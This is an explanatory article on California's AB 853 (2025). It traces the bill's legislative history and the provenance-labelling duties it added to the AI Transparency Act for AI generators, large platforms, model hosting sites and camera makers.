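# AB 853 (2025): California's extension of its AI Transparency Act to platforms, model hosts and cameras

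## California's rules on labelling AI-made content before 2025

AB 853, a 2025 California law, amends the California AI Transparency Act, which governs the marking of AI-generated images, video and audio. The Act originally covered only companies that make widely used AI generators. AB 853 delayed the Act's start date and added duties for large online platforms, websites that offer AI models for download, and makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders.

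This legislation responds to two worries. The first is that convincing fakes will deceive people. In *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), its analysis of AB 853, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a Hong Kong case in which a multinational company lost $25.6 million after scammers staged a video meeting where everyone except the victim was a deepfake. The second worry is that once people know how easy faking has become, anyone can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made. The Senate Judiciary Committee used the common term for this problem, the "liar's dividend", in *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024).

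The Assembly committee's staff wrote that, in theory, three steps would solve the problem: label everything that comes out of an AI generator as fake, label everything that comes out of a recording device as real, and make social media platforms show the labels. The terms "fake" and "real" overstate what a label can show. It can at best tell a viewer which tool made a file, and a camera can record a staged scene. SB 942 of 2024 took the first step. AB 3211, a bill from the same year that attempted all three, failed.

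### How a file carries its origin

Provenance data is information about where a digital file came from and how it has changed. It can be part of the file or linked to it. The simplest kind is metadata, a set of descriptors stored alongside the content. A photograph's metadata might list the camera, the time and the exact location. Metadata is easy to write and read, but it is also easily lost. When a platform re-encodes an upload or somebody takes a screenshot, software makes a new file that may not include the old metadata. Anyone who has the file can also edit plain metadata, and it can reveal personal details that the photographer never meant to publish.

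An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. The generator alters pixels or sound by amounts too small for a person to notice, in a pattern that matching software can find. Google launched a watermark of this kind, SynthID, for images in August 2023 and had extended it to music, video and text by May 2024. How well such marks hold up was disputed throughout the debates in Sacramento. The Assembly committee thought the technology was in its infancy and that screenshots, compression and ordinary editing programs could remove a watermark fairly easily. Trade groups opposing AB 3211 went further in a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee. They wrote that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every watermarking method then available and had also managed to insert false marks. The committee agreed that no method was foolproof.

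False watermarks deserve as much attention as lost ones. An AI system can add its watermark to a genuine photograph without otherwise changing how it looks. Anyone who posts that copy has apparent proof that a real event never happened, which strengthens the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when real evidence can be dismissed as fake.

Digital signatures help detect forgery. The signer's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the content and its provenance record, and anyone can check that code with the matching public key. The check fails if someone later changes the content or the record. A valid signature identifies who vouches for the information, but the information may still be false. Signatures also don't stop someone from removing the whole signed record, which leaves an ordinary file like one that was never signed.

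The main standard for signed provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), named OpenAI, Adobe, Google and Microsoft among the companies behind it, and the BBC is also a member. A sister group, the Content Authenticity Initiative, publishes free software for attaching such data to images, video and audio. It warns that the data can be lost when someone shares the file on a platform whose software does not support it. The usual remedy is to combine the data with a watermark or a digital fingerprint (a value computed from the content that lets a database recognise it), which points to a stored copy of the provenance record. A viewer can then recover the record if the file loses it.

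A viewer can learn something from a valid mark but almost nothing from a missing one, because the file may be an old photograph, a fake whose mark was removed, or the output of a generator that never marked its work. California relied mainly on marks rather than on software that looks for statistical traces of AI generation. The Senate committee noted that many existing detection tools suffered from inaccuracies and false positives.

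### SB 942: a duty to mark

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, added a new chapter to the state's Business and Professions Code. Senator Josh Becker wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 19 September 2024. As first enacted, the law applies to a "covered provider", meaning anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that generate text, but its marking duties cover only images, video and audio.

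A covered provider has three main duties, which the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), the codified text, sets out in some detail.

The provider must offer a free AI detection tool. A user uploads a file or gives a link to it, and the tool assesses whether the provider's own system created or altered the content. The tool must output any system provenance data it finds, but no personal provenance data. System provenance data is information about the type of device, system or service used, or about authenticity, that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user. The provider may not keep submitted content longer than the law's purposes require. Users must also be able to run the tool from other software, without visiting the provider's website.

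The provider must also let users add a manifest disclosure, a label that people can easily see or hear and that identifies the content as AI-generated. Because the label is optional, users who want to deceive people can leave it off.

For that reason most of the weight falls on the latent disclosure, a marking that software can read but a person does not readily notice. This one is mandatory, and it must convey four items, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

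- the name of the provider
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

The provider's detection tool must be able to find the latent disclosure, which must follow widely accepted industry standards and, "to the extent it is technically feasible", be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". A similar qualifier applies to the four items. Both metadata and watermarks were easy to remove in 2024, so the duty's practical effect depends a good deal on these qualifiers. The statute does not name C2PA or any other standard, leaving industry to choose the technique.

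Under SB 942, a provider that licenses its system to another company must also require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add latent disclosures. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A provider that breaks the law owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the money.

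The industry associations that fought AB 3211 also opposed SB 942. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them in June 2024 as TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. Unlike AB 3211, SB 942 became law. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but AB 853 later moved that date, and two 2026 laws have since rewritten some of the duties described here.

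### What SB 942 left undone

After SB 942 takes effect, a person who sees an AI-generated video in a social media feed will need to take several steps to benefit from the generating company's mark. They have to doubt the video, copy it or its link, guess which company's system might have made it, and find that company's detection tool. A negative result rules out only that company, so the viewer may have to try several. The platform may also have discarded the metadata during upload, in which case the tool can detect only a watermark, if there is one.

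SB 942 did not require platforms to look for provenance data, show it to anyone or leave it in the file. The Assembly committee observed in 2025 that viewers had to do the checking themselves. Some platforms voluntarily made some use of provenance data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used the C2PA standard to label AI-generated content, but its users could not view the underlying provenance data.

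SB 942 also did nothing to help prove that real photographs were authentic. If cameras signed their pictures, a news agency accused of faking an image could show which camera model took it and when. By April 2025, according to the committee, Nikon and Leica had developed cameras that could do this, while no smartphone on the market could. The committee thought cameras would be more practical to regulate than AI generators, because a limited number of manufacturers make cameras, while open-source code has spread generators far beyond the reach of any one law. The law also had no rule for websites from which people download AI models, including models that add no disclosure.

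### AB 3211: three industries in one bill

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, a Democrat who represents the East Bay, had tried to fill these gaps before SB 942 became law. She introduced AB 3211 in February 2024. Its sponsor was the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group that later sponsored AB 853. The Assembly passed AB 3211 by 62 votes to 0 on 22 May.

The version that reached the Senate, the California Legislature's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024, text of 10 June), required AI providers to put a "maximally indelible" watermark in all their systems' output, including text. Chatbots had to obtain each user's consent to talking with a machine before the conversation began. Large platforms had to detect synthetic content even when it carried no watermark, and both providers and platforms had to publish audited annual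 reports on the harm caused by synthetic content. A violation could cost $1 million or 5 percent of the violator's annual global revenue, whichever was greater.

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill by 8 votes to 2 but called the penalties "extremely excessive". It also recorded complaints from stakeholders who had been unable to review all the provisions before the hearing. Wicks agreed to reduce the fines and set a start date of 1 July 2026. Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, was more critical in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*.

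Amendments on 22 and 23 August narrowed the bill considerably, removing text content from its scope and dropping the chatbot rules. The amended version, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), still covered every stage of a file's life cycle.

Under the bill, makers of AI generators that could produce realistic images, video or audio had to attach provenance data that was difficult to remove, offer the public a detection tool, test whether the provenance data could be removed or forged, and send full reports of those tests to the state's Department of Technology. There was no user threshold, so the same duties applied to OpenAI and to a lone developer with a public model. Sites could not offer Californians generators that lacked the means to add provenance data. The bill also banned tools designed primarily to remove such data in ways likely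 to deceive consumers.

New recording devices had to let users attach provenance data, leave out personal details by default, and indicate when the feature was on. Manufacturers had to offer a software update for devices already sold if that was feasible and secure.

Platforms with at least 2,000,000 monthly users in California had to label synthetic content with any machine-readable provenance data they detected, and let users click through to inspect that data. Content without readable data would get the label "unknown provenance". Platforms also had to add their own name and the time of posting to the content they published. The maximum fine was now $100,000 for intentional or grossly negligent violations and $25,000 for others.

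### Who backed AB 3211, and how it died

The technology industry was divided over the bill. OpenAI sent Wicks a letter of support, as Tong reported in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024). In the letter, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that provenance standards could help people avoid confusing human-made content with photorealistic AI output. Adobe and Microsoft wrote similar letters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill*. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) also listed Digimarc and Steg.AI, which both sell watermarking technology, as supporters.

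This was a reversal for some of them. The Software Alliance, a trade body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe, had earlier called the bill "unworkable", partly because of tight deadlines for reporting watermark failures. Kobie noted in *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* that Wicks had since removed the reporting rule. The companies probably also found the bill easier to support because the duty to mark AI output required little change from them. OpenAI had already announced that it would add C2PA metadata to ChatGPT's images, and Adobe and Microsoft had helped to build the standard.

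In a letter of 26 August, TechNet (2024), joined by the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and NetChoice, told Wicks that the bill's requirement to scan and tag every upload went beyond what platforms could do. They wrote that this might be close to feasible for images, but not yet for video or audio. They objected that only a handful of cameras could attach provenance data, and proposed that each manufacturer offer at least one such product instead of changing its whole range. They also feared that reports on weaknesses in watermarking would help attackers, and that people would learn to ignore labels if everything carried one.

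The letter's objections were partly fair. The August text did require platforms to add data to the content they published, whether or not it was marked, and the camera market was as limited as the letter claimed. The complaint about unreliable detection fits the June text better. By late August, a platform no longer had to work out whether an unmarked file was AI-made and could label it "unknown provenance" instead. Besides businesses, the bill's opponents included Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that thought the bill too broad and wanted Wicks to concentrate on particularly harmful content.

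The cost to the state was another concern. SB 942 left enforcement to government lawyers and the courts, but AB 3211 put the Department of Technology in charge. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned of costs "in the tens of millions of dollars annually", although the ongoing costs the department listed add up to about $3.1 million a year. The department also doubted that it could hire the experts it needed, since private employers paid two to three times the state's top salaries.

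AB 3211 had cleared all three of its Senate committees and needed only a Senate floor vote and the Assembly's agreement to the changes before it could go to the governor. But on 31 August 2024, the last day of the session, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at the request of Senator Lena Gonzalez, and CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) lists it as failed. The official history gives no reason. A plausible reason is that AB 3211 was much broader than SB 942, which passed in the same weeks. SB 942 placed fairly narrow requirements on one industry, while AB 3211 would have placed many requirements on three industries and a state department, some of them relying on technology that barely existed.

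TechNet wrote in its August letter that it looked forward to continuing the work the following year. In 2025, Wicks reintroduced the platform and camera duties, this time as amendments to the law Becker had passed.

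## How the bill changed on its way to signature, and who supported or opposed it

Wicks introduced AB 853 on 19 February 2025 as a placeholder that only changed "any combination" to "a combination" in SB 942's section on detection tools. California legislators often file such bills to meet a deadline and add the substance later. An amendment on 28 March added the substance of AB 853, and three more versions followed on 23 May, 17 July and 5 September. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) reproduces all the versions, along with the votes and the committees' analyses.

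According to LegiScan's *CA AB853* (2025), two other Democrats joined Wicks on the bill: Senator Josh Becker, who had written SB 942, and Assemblymember Rick Zbur. CITED, the advocacy group behind AB 3211, was again the sponsor.

### From March to October

The short March text required platforms with more than 2,000,000 monthly users to keep any provenance data in the content people posted, and to show viewers either the data or a conspicuous sign that it was available. It also required makers of cameras, phones and recorders to let users switch on provenance data in the device's built-in capture app, and to open their secure provenance hardware to other companies' apps. It did not cover sites that host AI models. The new duties had no start date of their own, so they would have begun with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2026.

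The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed this version 11 to 1 on 22 April, though its staff suggested specifying what a camera should record and giving manufacturers more time. The staff also noted that "any available provenance data" could include personal details, and proposed that platforms keep only system provenance data. But they added that photojournalists might want their names to stay attached to their pictures.

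The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill unchanged a week later, by a vote of 9 to 0. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which Wicks chaired, then placed it on the suspense file, where bills with a cost to the state wait to be decided on together. The committee released it with extensive amendments on 23 May, by 11 to 0.

The amendments adopted much of the staff's advice and expanded the bill considerably. They required platforms to label content that carried provenance data, name the AI system that had made it, and let users inspect the details. Platforms could not remove system provenance data or digital signatures, and could not retain personal provenance data. Information inside a digital signature no longer counted as personal, so photojournalists could use one to keep their names on their work. Devices had to record their maker, their model and the time by default.

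The May text also contained two new prohibitions. Hosting sites could not offer Californians an AI system unless the system added disclosures that were very hard to remove, and software companies could not distribute tools designed mainly to remove latent disclosures. The Assembly passed the bill on 2 June by 58 votes to 2, with 19 members not voting.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved AB 853 by 11 to 0 on 15 July, after Wicks agreed to delay the device duties by two years. The 17 July text moved the start of those duties to 1 January 2028 and left the other duties unchanged.

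The Senate Committee on Appropriations passed the bill 5 to 2 on 29 August. Its analysis, *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025), reported that enforcement would cost the Department of Justice about $1 million or less, for two deputy attorneys general, an analyst and a legal secretary. The committee could not estimate the cost to the courts. Even so, the bill would require much less spending than AB 3211 would have.

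On 5 September, the Senate amended the bill on the floor to postpone the platform and hosting duties to 1 January 2027. The amendments also moved the start of the whole Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026. According to the Assembly's final analysis, this was meant to align it with the European Union's AI Act, which also requires developers to mark AI-generated content. Becker, who wrote the original Act, presented the bill on the Senate floor on 11 September, and it passed by 30 votes to 6. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 60 to 4 the next day, and Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

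### What the September amendments removed

The September text dropped or narrowed a good deal of what the Assembly had passed in June.

| Subject | Before 5 September | From 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising networks | Covered as large online platforms | Not covered |
| Web browsers | Covered since 23 May | Not covered |
| Messaging services | All that exceeded the user threshold | Only those that let a user send content to more than 100 people at once |
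| Personal provenance data | Platforms could not keep it | No such ban |
| Tools made mainly to remove latent disclosures | Banned | No such ban |
| Camera rules on first-use notice, an indicator, an opt-out and third-party apps | Required | Dropped |
| Hosting sites | Any website that made an AI system available for use | Only websites and apps that offer source code or model weights for download |

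The ban on removal tools is probably the most serious loss. A platform still may not knowingly strip system provenance data from an upload, but the uploader can strip it first, and AB 853 does not prohibit companies from selling software to do so. A ban might have kept one-click removal tools out of the main app stores, though it would not have stopped a determined forger.

The change on personal data is harder to judge. The May text required platforms to discard a photographer's name, unless it was inside a digital signature, as well as a home address accidentally left in a picture's metadata. The September text lets platforms keep or delete such details, because its rule against stripping covers only system provenance data and digital signatures.

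Camera users also lost some protections. The earlier text would have required devices to tell users about the provenance settings when they first recorded something, show an indicator whenever provenance data was being added, and let users opt out in the built-in app. The September text still requires devices to add latent disclosures by default. It refers to an "option" to include them, which suggests that users can turn them off, but it no longer gives users an explicit right to do so.

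The same round of amendments added several qualifiers. Platforms' duties cover only provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. The device rules apply only to the extent technically feasible, and only to devices first produced for sale in California in 2028 or later. Companies that only assemble devices are exempt, as are broadband and telecommunications providers.

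### Did the amendments also add duties?

TechNet's *Floor Alert*, a one-page message urging legislators to vote no, stated that the 5 September amendments "impose new obligations" on large platforms and hosting sites, and that the bill now contained "new, unvetted concepts". On 8 September, however, staff at the Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote that the same amendments narrowed the bill by adding exemptions and removing several requirements.

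The versions of the bill mostly support the Senate staff's account. Since 23 May, the bill had required platforms to label provenance data, let users inspect it and leave system data in place, and had barred hosting sites from offering systems that added no disclosures. TechNet had more than three months to respond to these duties, and the September version weakened most of them.

The claim has some merit, however. The May text required platforms to label any provenance data "detected" in content but did not expressly require them to look for it. The September text makes detection a separate duty. It also requires platforms to show the name of the camera that took a picture, whereas the May label had to name only AI systems. The new definition of a hosting platform excludes sites that only run a model for their visitors, but it makes clear that sites offering models for download are covered.

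TechNet's complaint about the lack of time for discussion was stronger, because both houses voted within a week of the amendments. The hosting rule in particular had attracted little attention. It was added only after both of the Assembly's policy committees had finished with the bill, and the analysis given to Assembly members before the June vote did not list it among the major provisions.

### The supporters' case

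Wicks said the bill would help people understand where content came from and "discern what is real and what is inauthentic". CITED wrote that SB 942 dealt with AI generators, but the public also needed help when a camera records something and when a platform distributes it. Cameras would supply evidence that a picture had come from a real device. Platforms would then show the source of each item, and viewers could decide whether to trust it.

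CITED overstated the bill's effect when it wrote that the public would be able to "easily differentiate" human from AI-generated content, because people can infer almost nothing from a missing mark. But its case for the platform rule does not depend on that claim. As the Assembly privacy committee pointed out, most people encounter digital content on large platforms, so a label there would reach them.

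The industry's main argument against AB 853 was that a law would disrupt voluntary work on standards. Consumer Reports, the consumer advocacy group, expected the bill to speed up the adoption of standards such as C2PA's, as the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded. Consumer Reports' prediction seems more plausible, at least for platforms. Meta already used C2PA's standard, so it lacked only a reason to show users the data.

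The other supporters were Tech Oversight California, TechEquity Action, Transparency Coalition.ai and Truepic. Truepic sells technology for verifying where images come from, so it had a commercial interest in a law that would create demand for it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed Truepic and Transparency Coalition.ai as supporters but did not print their arguments.

Legislative staff illustrated the problem with some cases the bill would help with and others it would do little about. The Assembly's floor analyses began with sexual deepfakes, including fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students that circulated at a California middle school in February 2024. A provenance label would not help those students much, because such images humiliate people even when everyone knows they are fake.

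The Senate Judiciary Committee took a better example from the Los Angeles protests of June 2025. It quoted a Politico article about AI-generated videos from both political sides. One video showed a protester preaching peace and then throwing a Molotov cocktail. Viewers would have learned something important from a label naming the AI video generator. But the same article reported research suggesting that AI misinformation rarely changes minds and mostly reinforces what people already believe. If that is right, some of the people who most need the label will ignore it.

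### The objections and what came of them

TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill from the first hearing. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, had joined them by July. They objected mainly that the technology was not ready. The Consumer Technology Association wrote that AB 853 tried to legislate "before the tools for compliance are widely available", and added that its own published standard, ANSI/CTA-2125, also needed time to gain acceptance.

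The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted part of this and knew of no video camera that could attach provenance data. But it argued that Nikon's and Leica's cameras proved the hardware was possible, and that a legal duty and the free software already available would push manufacturers to adopt the technology. It also noted that Samsung had announced a phone with a tool for reading provenance data.

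The amendments gave the industry more than this reply did. The July amendments gave device makers two more years, and the September amendments tied the platform and device duties to widely adopted specifications. If no standard for voice recorders, for example, becomes widely adopted, their makers have little to comply with. This largely meets the objection about immature standards, but it makes the duties depend on how fast the industry adopts them. The Floor Alert acknowledged the new references to feasibility and standards bodies but still called the device rules "commercially impractical".

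Opponents also thought it premature to extend SB 942 before anyone had seen it work. Wicks did not wait for results, but the September amendments postponed SB 942's original duties to August 2026 and set the platform duties to begin five months later. This gave legislators only a short period to learn from the original duties before the platform duties began.

TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association made two unsuccessful proposals on cameras. They revived the 2024 idea of requiring each manufacturer to offer at least one product with provenance features, rather than include them in every product, so that customers who did not want the technology would not have to pay for it. They also asked to exempt equipment sold to businesses, whose needs they described as "sharply different" from consumers'. The bill defines a capture device as anything that can record photographs,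 audio or video, which would include a factory's inspection camera as well as a phone. No version exempted business equipment, and no reason appears in the published analyses. Because the bill covers only new devices, manufacturers avoid the cost of changing models already on sale.

The opponents had more success on lost data. They warned that provenance data can disappear for innocent reasons, such as when a platform compresses a video, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces. In April they recommended replacing the duty to retain data with a ban on intentionally removing it. The May text made that change but left out the reference to intent. In September the Senate limited the ban to "knowingly" stripping data, and required compliance only to the extent technically feasible. This is close to what the opponents had requested. It could also leave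 much room for argument, because a platform that compresses every upload with software known to discard metadata might be said to strip it knowingly.

TechNet asked whether a platform would be responsible for provenance data in third-party content, and the bill never answered the question. Social media posts often include a video or an article that another company stores, and search engines display pictures from sites they do not control. The March text referred to content "provided to, or posted on" a platform. Later versions referred to content "distributed on" it, which is if anything broader, and none of them defined the phrase. TechNet was still raising the issue in September, and also asked who is liable when somebody alters content after its creation. The word "knowingly" protects a platform that receives a file whose marks are already gone, but it does not establish what a platform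 must do about content stored elsewhere.

TechNet and its ally also argued that a law aimed at large platforms would miss the fringe sites least likely to follow standards voluntarily. That is true, and the bill kept its threshold of 2,000,000 users. But it is a weak reason to exempt large platforms, because a fake that starts on an obscure site usually has to reach a bigger one to do much damage.

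The opponents' remaining concern in April was that a duty to retain provenance data could expose sensitive information about users, even if the law distinguished personal data from system data. The May amendments addressed this by protecting only system data and signatures from removal and by forbidding platforms to keep personal data. The September amendments dropped the ban on keeping personal data.

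Privacy might also explain why California Civil Liberties Advocacy opposed the bill, but the legislature's analyses list the group without giving its reasons. They also give no reasons for the opposition of the Recording Industry Association of America, which was not on the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of opponents in July but was listed in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' report of 29 August.

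The Senate's final lists of supporters and opponents omit some of the organisations with most at stake. They name no camera manufacturer and no site that hosts AI models, although the bill imposed a new prohibition on hosting sites. Also missing are C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative, whose voluntary work the bill would in effect turn into a legal benchmark, and OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft, which had all written in support of AB 3211 a year earlier. Trade associations may have spoken for some of these companies.

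## What AB 853 required when it was signed in October 2025

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it became Chapter 674 of that year's laws. The five-page bill amended the Act's sections on definitions, penalties and the start date, and added one section each for platforms, hosting sites and device makers.

### A start date shared with Europe

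AB 853 moved the start of the whole Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026. This gave makers of widely used AI generators seven more months to meet all of SB 942's requirements: the free detection tool, the optional visible label, the compulsory latent disclosure and the licence terms.

Legislators wanted the Act to take effect at the same time as Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which was also due to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The later start date also gave AI companies more time to build marking into their products, as Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reported.

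The EU then kept the 2 August 2026 deadline for new systems only. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", made this change and was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the deadline. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August had to mark their output from that day, but providers of older systems had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a longer grace period, to 2 February 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

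AB 853 made no exception for older systems, so for four months a popular generator launched in 2025 had to mark its images under California's Act but not yet under Article 50(2). The Office of Senator Josh Becker's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), whose title gives California's start date a day early, includes a statement from the academics who chaired the EU's working group on marking. They gave 2 August as the European start date without mentioning the EU's grace period for older systems. The gap between the two laws probably did little harm, because a company that had built marking for California had little reason to switch it off for Europe.

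### Large online platforms

The platform duties, in section 22757.3.1, begin on 1 January 2027. They apply to public-facing social media platforms, file-sharing platforms, mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines that distribute content to people who did not help to create it. The platform must have exceeded 2,000,000 unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. AB 3211 had counted only users in California, but AB 853 does not mention where the users live, so it appears to cover a service with few users in California and many elsewhere. It also does not specify whether a single month above 2,000,000 is enough.

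A messaging service counts as a mass messaging platform if it allows users to send content to more than 100 people simultaneously, regardless of how many users it has or how often they message large groups. An app that allows groups of 500 qualifies even if most people use it to write to their families. The duties then apply to all content distributed on the app, with no exemption for private chats. An operator whose servers cannot read encrypted messages would presumably have to run the checks on users' phones.

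AB 853 kept SB 942's exemption for services that provide exclusively "non-user-generated" games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences. A streaming service that shows only studio films therefore has no platform duties.

A platform must detect whether content carries provenance data. It must provide an interface that shows users when system provenance data "reliably indicates" that an AI system generated or substantially altered the content, or that a capture device recorded it. The interface must make these facts clearly and conspicuously available: whether provenance data exists, the name of the AI system or device, and whether there are any digital signatures.

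Platforms must then let users inspect all available system provenance data. They can show the data directly, link to a website or app that shows it, or let users download the content with the data attached. AB 2713 revised the download option in 2026.

The text does not prescribe wording, such as "AI-generated", or a position on the screen. It also leaves the platform to judge what counts as reliable. A valid signature from a known company is good evidence of where a file came from, but anyone can type a camera's name into plain metadata. The Act does not specify what a platform should do with data that fails a signature check.

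AB 853 also leaves unclear what a platform must show when a file carries no provenance data, whereas AB 3211 would have required the label "unknown provenance". The better reading is that a platform may show nothing when it finds no data pointing to an AI system or a capture device, because the interface's stated purpose is to disclose such data. However, the interface must show "whether provenance data is available", which could mean a notice on every unmarked post.

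The ban on knowingly stripping system provenance data and digital signatures covers only removal. A platform that resizes a photograph can leave the signature attached, but the signature may then fail its check because the content has changed. In *California’s AI Transparency Act (CAITA) May be Amended* (2025), the law firm Crowell expected platforms to face costs for storing, managing and securing the data. But AB 853 does not require a separate archive, so a platform that leaves the data inside files it already stores should avoid much of that expense.

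The detection and inspection requirements and the ban on stripping apply only to data that complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". Because of this limit, platforms don't have to read every company's private watermark. AB 853 names no specification, but C2PA's is in practice the only candidate for images, video and audio, according to *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an August 2026 post on an engineering blog.

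It also creates a gap, because SB 942 set a looser test for AI companies. Their marks had to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards" but did not have to follow a standards body's specification, so a company could arguably comply by using a mark that no platform had to read. Becker raised this problem in his statement for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), warning of a "fragmented ecosystem" in which information about a file never reaches the people who see it.

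### Websites that offer AI models

Section 22757.3.2 also applies from 1 January 2027. It forbids hosting platforms from knowingly making available an AI system "that does not place disclosures pursuant to Section 22757.3", which contains SB 942's marking duties. A hosting platform is a website or app that lets Californians download a generative AI system's source code or model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), whether or not the download is free. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers large sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The engineering blog pointed out that it also covers a university's mirror or a single project's release page.

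The Act defines a "GenAI hosting platform", but the ban applies to a "GenAI system hosting platform", which the Act never defines. A court would probably reject a defendant's argument that the ban therefore does not apply to sites that meet the definition. The official digest printed with the bill refers to a "GenAI system hosting platform, as defined", and the definition would serve no purpose if it described something else.

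A more serious ambiguity is whether the hosting ban covers models with few users. SB 942 required marking only from covered providers, whose systems had over 1,000,000 monthly users, but the ban refers to any "GenAI system", a term with no user threshold. Suppose a student publishes an image generator that has 500 users and adds no marks. On a narrow reading, section 22757.3 required nothing of the student, so a site could keep offering the model. On a broad reading, the site would have to remove the model because it does not place the disclosures that the section describes.

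The engineering blog took the narrow view that hosts had to worry only about models from roughly a dozen companies. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) summarised the ban without mentioning a threshold, which fits the broad view, but did not discuss the question. The wording gives the broad view some support, because the Act elsewhere refers to "the covered provider's GenAI system" when it means only the large systems, and the legislature could have used that phrase here.

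Read literally, however, the ban would force sites to remove every text-only language model, an absurd result. The definition of a generative AI system includes systems that generate text, but the marking duties apply only to images, video and audio, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes, so a text-only model places no disclosures under section 22757.3. A court could avoid this result by reading the ban to cover only systems that lack disclosures the section requires of their makers. This narrower reading is stronger because in October 2025 the section required no disclosures from makers below the threshold. SB 1000 largely settled the matter by deleting the threshold on 30 September 2026, before the ban took effect.

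The word "knowingly" protects a site that does not know how an uploaded model behaves, and AB 853 does not require sites to test models. A site would find it harder to claim it didn't know after someone had sent it evidence that a model adds no marks. The blog predicted that, with the threshold gone, hosts would filter uploads, block visitors by location or make uploaders attest that their models comply, rather than assess each model carefully.

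A compliant model may stop complying after someone downloads it, because a user with the weights can disable the marking step or train the model to stop adding marks. SB 942 required marks to be extraordinarily difficult to remove only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and makers of downloadable models would have to rely heavily on that qualifier.

### Cameras, phones and recorders

The device rules, in section 22757.3.3, start on 1 January 2028. A manufacturer must give users the option to include a latent disclosure with three items of information:

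- the manufacturer's name
- the device's name and version number
- the time and date when the device created or altered the content

Capture devices do not have to include a unique identifier, as AI generators did. They also do not have to record a location or the owner's name, although the Office of Senator Josh Becker wrote that devices would provide information about "when, where, and how" content originated.

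The same section requires manufacturers to embed latent disclosures "by default". Even the bill's opponents took this, together with the "option", to mean that customers could turn the feature off. TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association described a default "with opt-out functionality" in comments included in the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). The list of three items is part of the option requirement, while the default rule mentions only "latent disclosures". A manufacturer might therefore argue that the default disclosure can contain less information, though legislators probably had the same disclosure in mind both times.

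A larger gap is that AB 853 does not require cameras to sign anything. It also does not require a camera's mark to be difficult to remove, as SB 942 did for AI generators. Cameras and phones have for many years used a metadata format that can list the maker, the model and the time. A manufacturer could argue that this metadata is a latent disclosure that follows a widely adopted specification. If that is right, some manufacturers could comply without changing much, and their photographs would carry data that anyone can edit. A platform might then reasonably decide that the data does not "reliably" show that a camera took the picture, and leave it out of the interface.

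The rules cover devices "first produced for sale in the state on or after January 1, 2028". This most likely refers to models rather than individual units, since each unit is produced only once and "first" would otherwise be redundant. On that reading, a phone that went on sale in late 2027 would remain exempt even if its maker kept manufacturing it for years.

Manufacturers must comply only to the extent technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications. The text does not specify whether feasibility includes cost. For example, the maker of a cheap voice recorder could perhaps add the necessary hardware, but only by raising the price so much that few people would buy it.

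### Penalties

AB 853 extended SB 942's penalty of $5,000 per violation to the new duties. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels still enforce the law, and they recover reasonable costs and legal fees if they win. The statute fixes the penalty amount and does not mention district attorneys, although Piedmont Exedra reported that district attorneys could bring cases and that fines could be "up to" $5,000.

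For AI providers, large platforms and device makers, each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation. A platform that had no provenance interface for 30 days would owe at least $150,000, at $5,000 a day. A full year at that rate would cost $1,825,000, a small sum for the largest platforms.

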